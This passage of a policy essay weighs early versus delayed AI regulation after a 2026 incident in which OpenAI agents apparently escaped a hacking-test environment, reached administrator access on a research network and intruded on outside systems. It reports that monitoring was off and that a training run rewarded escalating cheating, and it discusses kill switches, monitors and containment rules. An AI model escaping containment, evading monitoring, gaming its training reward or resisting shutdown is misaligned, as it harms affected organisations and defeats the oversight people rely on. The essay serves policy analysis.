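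The last three practices tell companies to coordinate with the organisations affected, notify the government and share information publicly. Townsend (2026) notes in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that all of this remains voluntary. On 3 December, Eddy (2026) reported in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA had followed up with advice for organisations that such agents might attack.

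### Five weeks and twelve weeks

| Measure | Date | Days after OpenAI's disclosure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Late June | Before the intrusion | Apparently no floor vote |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | 2 | Apparently no floor vote |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | 2 | Apparently no floor vote |
| White House accord | 29 September | 70 | Signed, voluntary |
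| Key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | 16 October | 87 | Published, voluntary |
| Outside auditors under the accord | 31 December | 163 | Due |
| Minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | 194 | Due |

In 1988, officials met to review the Morris worm within six days and announced CERT after 34 days. By that measure the government of 2026 was slower, taking ten weeks to get signatures on a voluntary accord and more than twelve to publish advice. But in July 2026 there were already agencies, response teams and a draft federal law, whereas CERT had filled a complete gap. Congress also produced bills to regulate developers within two days, while California adopted the first general security law for connected products 30 years after the Morris worm.

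The bills could appear so quickly because people had been working on the problem before it hurt anyone. An early draft that is wrong in places still gives legislators something to amend after a failure. They began amending the FRONTIER Act in August, but early drafting helps little if they never vote on the bill.

OpenAI acted sooner than any government, as Microsoft had after the worms of 2001 to 2003. It locked away the model mainly responsible, paused some of its training and began requiring automatic monitoring of its more capable models whenever they can use tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff must now stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

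### What would have stopped the agents

The intrusion happened partly because the test environment leaked, the monitoring was off, and the warning from May did not reach the right people. OpenAI also found that a training run behind the main model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating.

The October practices address most of these. The agencies advise companies to give each agent only the access its task needs, to send any necessary internet traffic through a monitored gateway, and to build defences assuming that agents will often find the holes in them. They also advise companies to decide in advance what counts as an incident or near miss, and to rehearse their response. This is roughly what OpenAI lacked in May. The agencies warn companies against relying on AI alone to monitor AI. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies relied almost entirely on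 AI for this, because the tests produce too much data for people to read. OpenAI's remedy would extend this reliance, with the eventual aim of fully automatic shutdowns.

Whether the accord addresses the causes depends on what the auditors examine. An auditor who asked which tests the monitoring covered could have found OpenAI's gap in an afternoon, but would have missed it by checking only that the company had a monitoring policy. Critics already complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research groups for outside testing, and ask why the companies don't use established security firms.

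A kill switch fits the incident less well. OpenAI was able to stop the tests, and began doing so on the day of the alert, but for eight days it didn't know that it needed to. The bill's duties to report incidents and keep records are therefore more relevant to what happened than its title is. Still, by 19 July the agents had administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network, and agents with that much control might one day be able to interfere with a shutdown. The kill switch requirement is a precaution against that. The incident gives less support for letting Homeland Security order a shutdown, since OpenAI didn't need an order. Sanders's ban on superintelligence goes well beyond anything the intrusion demonstrated, and would need a separate justification.

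The FRONTIER Act's audits and incident reports would help, but its assessments of catastrophic risk address far larger dangers than this intrusion. In August the bill still relied on developers to contain their models, without specifying how. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add explicit containment rules, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. Such rules would address the cause directly, but their wording matters. OpenAI had tested the environment its agents escaped from, so that environment might well have passed an inspection against a fixed list of features. A rule could instead forbid agents from reaching outside systems during a hacking test and require companies to watch for breaches and report them. Companies would then be free to change their methods as the agents improve.

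The sponsors also want to avoid a patchwork of state laws. If the final version overrides those laws, its definition of an incident will replace the one that California, New York and Illinois share. If the new definition is just as narrow, it will be harder to correct, because no state could adopt a broader one.

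## When waiting for a failure costs less than acting early

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem that legislators face when they have to define an AI incident before they have seen many of them. While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

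People who want to wait can cite the first half of this dilemma, and people who want to act early can cite the second. The dilemma doesn't settle their argument, because it gives no way to compare the harm from a mistaken rule with that from a late one.

### New technologies and familiar harms

The dilemma is also less general than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, tests it against about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Regulators did well with new technologies that caused harm in familiar ways. People can know what smoke from a new industrial process will do to their lungs, for example, without understanding the process in detail. Regulators had much more trouble when the mechanism of harm was new. When chemists discovered in the 1970s that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, those gases were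 already in use all over the world. The article concludes that a new mechanism of harm predicts difficulty and delay better than a new technology does.

This supports treating known mechanisms, such as the guessable passwords of 1988, as a category of their own.

AI is a harder case. The article lists it among technologies defined so loosely that one name covers many different activities. A rule aimed at the name will tend to catch harmless activities and miss dangerous ones. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on governing AI, adds that some early attempts to regulate cyber activities were also too broad. A rule about a specific path to harm, such as an AI agent accessing outside computers during a hacking test, avoids much of this problem.

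The record of success includes many cases in which control came late and then caught up. For example, millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone cleaned up their exhaust. According to the article, this counts as success only if the harm builds up gradually and people can still reverse it.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He advised people to prefer decisions they could correct, such as building many small power stations instead of a few huge ones. According to Genus and Stirling, this advice meant keeping several technical options open, choosing those with low fixed costs when the cost of fixing a mistake was unknown, and favouring technologies whose faults show up quickly and cost little to repair.

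The same test applies to rules. The OSI mandate was easy to undo, but export-grade encryption was not. Genus and Stirling mainly criticize Collingridge for saying little about who should take part in these decisions. That omission matters here too, because the people burdened by a rule are often not the people harmed by a failure.

### The value of keeping options open

Economists can describe the benefit of waiting more exactly. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land. Suppose a planner is considering damming a valley. The dam will be worth 10 more than the untouched valley if demand for electricity grows, and 6 less if it doesn't. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the dam is worth 2 more on average, and a planner who has to decide today should build it.

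A planner who can wait until the demand is clear will build only in the good case. That is worth 10 half the time and nothing the other half, or 5 on average. The difference of 3 is the option value, the benefit of being able to decide after learning more. (The example ignores what the dam would have earned in the meantime.) In general,

option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

where D and P are the future benefits of developing and preserving the land, and E is the average over possible outcomes. It can never be negative, because extra information can't make a sensible planner's choice worse on average.

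Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, shows that when this argument is applied to regulation, it can favor either waiting or acting early. When a government makes power stations install equipment to clean their smoke, the companies can't recover the money even if the smoke turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases that build up in the meantime stay in the atmosphere for many years, which is a reason to act. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits misses both effects, and which one is larger depends on the case.

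*Irreversible and Catastrophic*, a legal analysis of precaution, recommends that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm pay to keep the option of preventing it later. It also warns that acting and waiting can sometimes both cause irreversible harm. With AI, people could die because early rules delayed a medical treatment or because rules came too late to protect them.

Waiting is useful only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime, as Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive with time whatever anyone did with the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning", and it is a reasonable assumption about electricity demand.

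Waiting is a poor way to learn about AI. In May 2026 a team at OpenAI saw an agent reach the internet when it should not have, and a legislator learned nothing by waiting for evidence over the next two months. The option value of waiting therefore depends on who has the evidence and whether they must share it. Some information also comes only from use, so banning a technology would stop people from learning about it.

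### When the loss reaches 33

The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate the trade-off. The cost of writing and following a rule is 1, and everything else is in the same unit.

- If the rule is aimed at the wrong thing, it costs another 5 in wasted work and later correction, and it prevents nothing.
- Half of early rules are wrong.
- Without a well-aimed rule, there is a 20 percent chance of one failure, which causes a loss of L.
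- A rule written after the failure is always right.

A government that acts early always pays 1. Half the time it pays 5 more and remains exposed to the failure, so its average cost is

1 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × L = 3.5 + 0.1L

A government that waits pays nothing unless the failure happens. If it does, the country suffers the loss and then pays for the rule:

0.2 × (L + 1) = 0.2 + 0.2L

The two costs are equal when L is 33, so waiting is cheaper only if the failure would do less than 33 times as much damage as the rule costs.

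The answer is very sensitive to how often early rules are wrong.

| Share of early rules that are wrong | Average cost of acting early | Average cost of waiting | Acting early is cheaper when L is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.5 + 0.02L | 0.2 + 0.2L | About 7 |
| 50 percent | 3.5 + 0.1L | 0.2 + 0.2L | 33 |
| 80 percent | 5 + 0.16L | 0.2 + 0.2L | 120 |

A ban on shared factory passwords belongs near the top of this table and the OSI mandate near the bottom. People who agree about how bad a failure would be can still disagree about when to act if they have different kinds of rule in mind.

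The calculation leaves out a lot, and some of the omissions make waiting look better than it is. It assumes only one failure before the right rule is in place, but American hospitals waited 14 years for a binding rule on the software in medical devices after a worm first infected their scanners. If three failures of the same size happen before the right rule, the threshold falls from 33 to 11. The calculation also assumes that people learn the right lesson from a failure. If half the rules written afterwards are also wrong, and cost the same 5 extra, the threshold falls only to 28, because the government writes those rules only if the failure happens.

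A wrong rule may do more harm than just wasting money. Export-grade encryption, for example, left a weakness that attackers could exploit. A wrong rule may also use up the political will to write a better one. A near miss can sometimes teach the same lesson as a failure with almost no damage, provided that somebody reports it.

These calculations also leave out how losses and costs are distributed. A country may benefit on average while a hospital's patients bear all the losses and software companies bear all the costs of compliance. The value of L can't determine whether that is fair.

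### Preparing to absorb harm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anyone should base AI policy on such calculations. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as insurers have for car accidents, or an exact model, as in poker. Neither exists for the danger from advanced AI, so the 20 percent in the example above would be a guess, and forecasters' estimates can differ by orders of magnitude.

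This is a strong objection to letting the formula decide, but a weaker one to using it to find out which assumptions matter. A government that waits has also made a judgment about the likely damage, even if it never writes down a number.

They propose to rely mainly on resilience, the capacity of a system to take harm and keep working. Much of this has to happen before the harm does, so it is quite different from doing nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four groups:

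- general protection for institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press;
- more knowledge and skill, including technical staff in government, research on risks, and transparency from developers of high-stakes systems;
- direct preparation, such as early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI;
- competition and openly released models, so that no single company or regulator becomes a point of failure.

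They think the first three would help whatever AI turns out to be like. They recommend the last more cautiously because, if their view of AI is wrong, open models could make a superintelligent system harder to contain.

They oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can have powerful AI. They argue that it would need ever more intrusive enforcement as training gets cheaper, and that if the world relied on a few models, everyone would be exposed to the same flaws, much as one worm could attack most of the world's Windows machines. They also warn that rules can fix categories too early. For example, a law that labels all AI used in hiring "high-risk" treats a program that reads scanned forms the same as one that rejects applicants.

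The writer Derek Thompson objected that AI's unforeseen abilities justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, using worms as an example. Society defended itself against them without restricting access to computers. Companies improved operating systems, tested software automatically, paid people who reported flaws and got better at patching. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the change was painful, that teenagers could knock major websites offline, and that government action could plausibly have reduced the harm.

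The best case against relying on resilience is that somebody has to pay for preparation before a failure, when it is easy to put off. Many English hospitals had not installed an available patch that would have stopped WannaCry. A working system of incident response teams took about fifteen years to build. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that governments have neglected this work, and blame a political system that has made it very hard to pass laws and fund programmes. They describe the problem well, but a strategy that depends on governments getting better at ordinary policymaking may not be ready in time.

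The two authors answer that restrictions would provide only a few months before openly available models caught up, so countries will need the defences anyway. This is a persuasive reason to build defences, but a few months would still help if hospitals and software makers used them to repair their systems. The authors acknowledge this, and say that testing before release could give defenders a head start. They disagree with supporters of early rules mostly about licences and bans, and much less about reporting and testing.

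### Demands for evidence and rules that produce it

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, attack the demand for strong evidence more directly. They criticize, among other statements, Newsom's veto message and Casado's argument that governments should first understand AI's marginal risk. They compare these with a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a physicist who wrote in 1990 that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic steps. They print the two older statements beside a line from a 2024 letter against California's SB 1047, with the subjects blacked out, and ask readers to guess which is which.

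It also gives reasons to expect lopsided evidence on AI. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Harms to society are harder to measure than a program's test scores. Many academics who study AI have worked for the industry or taken its money. A run of good results can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine times before it was destroyed during a launch.

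The comparison with tobacco is useful as a warning, but it is a weak argument because people with a financial interest in delay are sometimes right that the evidence is thin. By 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, while in early 2025 there was little evidence that AI would cause a catastrophe. The essay's historical examples also all come from debates in which the people giving the warning were right, but the OSI mandate shows that officials can act confidently on a forecast and be wrong.

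The more important part of the essay distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

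They list 15 goals for such rules, including a register of the most capable systems, outside risk assessments, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and records of how a company would shut a system down. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these goals, and the United States had fully adopted one, a national AI safety institute. California has since passed laws on several of the others.

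*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, similarly compares committing now, waiting, and paying for a small trial. The trial is worth its price only if what the company learns improves its later decision.

The earlier calculation can show how much such a rule might be worth. Suppose a reporting rule costs 0.5 and has an even chance of showing, before any failure, which safety rule is right. If it succeeds, the government writes that rule for 1 and prevents the loss. If it doesn't, the government waits as before. The average cost is

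0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.2L) = 1.1 + 0.1L

A reporting rule costs 2.4 less than acting early at any value of L, and less than waiting once L is above 9. Many failures too small to justify an early safety rule could therefore justify a reporting rule.

Critics say that process rules burden developers and lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that the large companies have already promised to do much of this work. They add that if the reports lead to stricter laws, it will be because the evidence persuaded people. Both answers are reasonable, though they are more convincing for a large company like OpenAI than for one with ten employees.

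More seriously, a reporting rule produces useful evidence only if it requires companies to report the right facts, and choosing those facts takes some of the same foresight as writing a safety rule. California's definition of an incident arguably left out the Hugging Face intrusion. If the chance that the reports reveal the right rule is one in ten instead of one in two, reporting beats waiting only when L is above 29, which is hardly better than acting early. Companies can also fill in forms without learning anything, as computer makers did when they hired people to write documents for the Orange Book's evaluators.

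Casper and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They quote legal advice that warns engineers against putting dangers in writing, because a court may read it later. They propose requiring the records, publishing redacted versions, and letting judges compare a company's precautions with those of its rivals. That might work, or companies might word the records so carefully that they reveal little. But a badly drafted reporting rule is usually easy to correct.

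People now agree on this point more than the essay's tone suggests. The essay criticised an article by Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and 15 others for calling for evidence without giving regulators a clear role in collecting it. Bommasani and Li then worked on the California report, which gave regulators that role. Narayanan and Kapoor also support rules of this kind.

### Harms that nobody can repair

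Reports and repairs help most when the early failures are survivable. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Kolt considers failures that might not be, and argues that governments should try to anticipate rare AI harms on the scale of a pandemic or a financial crisis. Prevention can be much cheaper than repair, it can leave later governments free to choose a different policy, and some losses cannot be compensated. His example is an attack on the AI systems that keep aircraft safe, which kills as many people as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and is followed by a war.

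Kolt takes Collingridge's dilemma seriously. He prefers several different measures that are unlikely to fail together, run by more than one regulator, to a single sweeping early rule, and he wants governments to test them. For example, a government could reward people who find flaws in high-risk systems, vary the size of the reward at random to see what works, and plant a few flaws to check whether anyone finds them. Hardly any of the rules in the historical cases had such a test.

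Kolt's most disputed principle is that officials should give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Sunstein (2003) objects to strict versions of the precautionary principle, which restrict an activity until somebody shows that it is safe. He argues that inaction and regulation both carry risks, so a principle that forbids all risky steps forbids everything and is "literally paralyzing". Kolt agrees, and uses a narrower idea that Sunstein has also explored, the maximin principle, under which officials choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein considers this a poor guide to most decisions but useful when nobody can assign probabilities to a possible catastrophe.

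The calculation shows both the appeal of this principle and its danger. If L is large enough, acting early is cheaper no matter how often early rules are wrong, provided some of them work and the wrong ones do no further harm. Someone who imagines a large enough disaster can therefore justify almost any rule. But suppose a wrong rule also doubles the chance of the failure, from 20 to 40 percent. Acting early then costs 3.5 + 0.2L on average, while waiting still costs 0.2 + 0.2L, so waiting is cheaper by 3.3 however large the disaster is.

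A safety rule could plausibly backfire in this way, much as AI safeguards hampered the defenders at Hugging Face. Supporters of a particular rule therefore have to show that it is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, however large the catastrophe might be. That requires at least a plausible mechanism. Kolt's case is strongest for measures that would be useful even if the catastrophe he fears never came, such as outside tests and several independent layers of protection.

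### Commitments with a trigger

A rule can be written now but take effect only when a test finds a dangerous capability, which avoids the choice between acting early and waiting. A company might promise, for example, not to release a model that can give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon until specified safeguards are in place. Most of the burden then comes only after there is evidence of danger, as people who distrust forecasts want, and the response is already written, which helps those who fear delay.

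Anthropic published the first well-known policy of this kind in September 2023. The company promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

Some of the triggers have worked. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security and safeguards with Claude Opus 4, without waiting for anyone to be hurt, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons.

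The promises to stop have done worse. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The Next Web reported in November that the organisers of a public statement calling the company unsafe cited that decision. OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the top level of its scale, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. A company's model can therefore publicly cross a threshold while the company itself decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

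Competition explains much of the weakness. A company that stops alone falls behind its rivals and may do little for safety. At the end of November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. A trigger that applied to every developer would avoid this problem, but only governments could impose one.

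A trigger also depends on the test used to measure a model's abilities. Kolt points out that researchers see only the abilities they look for and may miss others. Even a perfect test would have done little about the Hugging Face intrusion, where containment and monitoring failed. A useful trigger would also have to respond to near misses like the one in May.

California's SB 53 has made part of this system binding, but it lets each company decide what to promise. The law was already in force when Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause.
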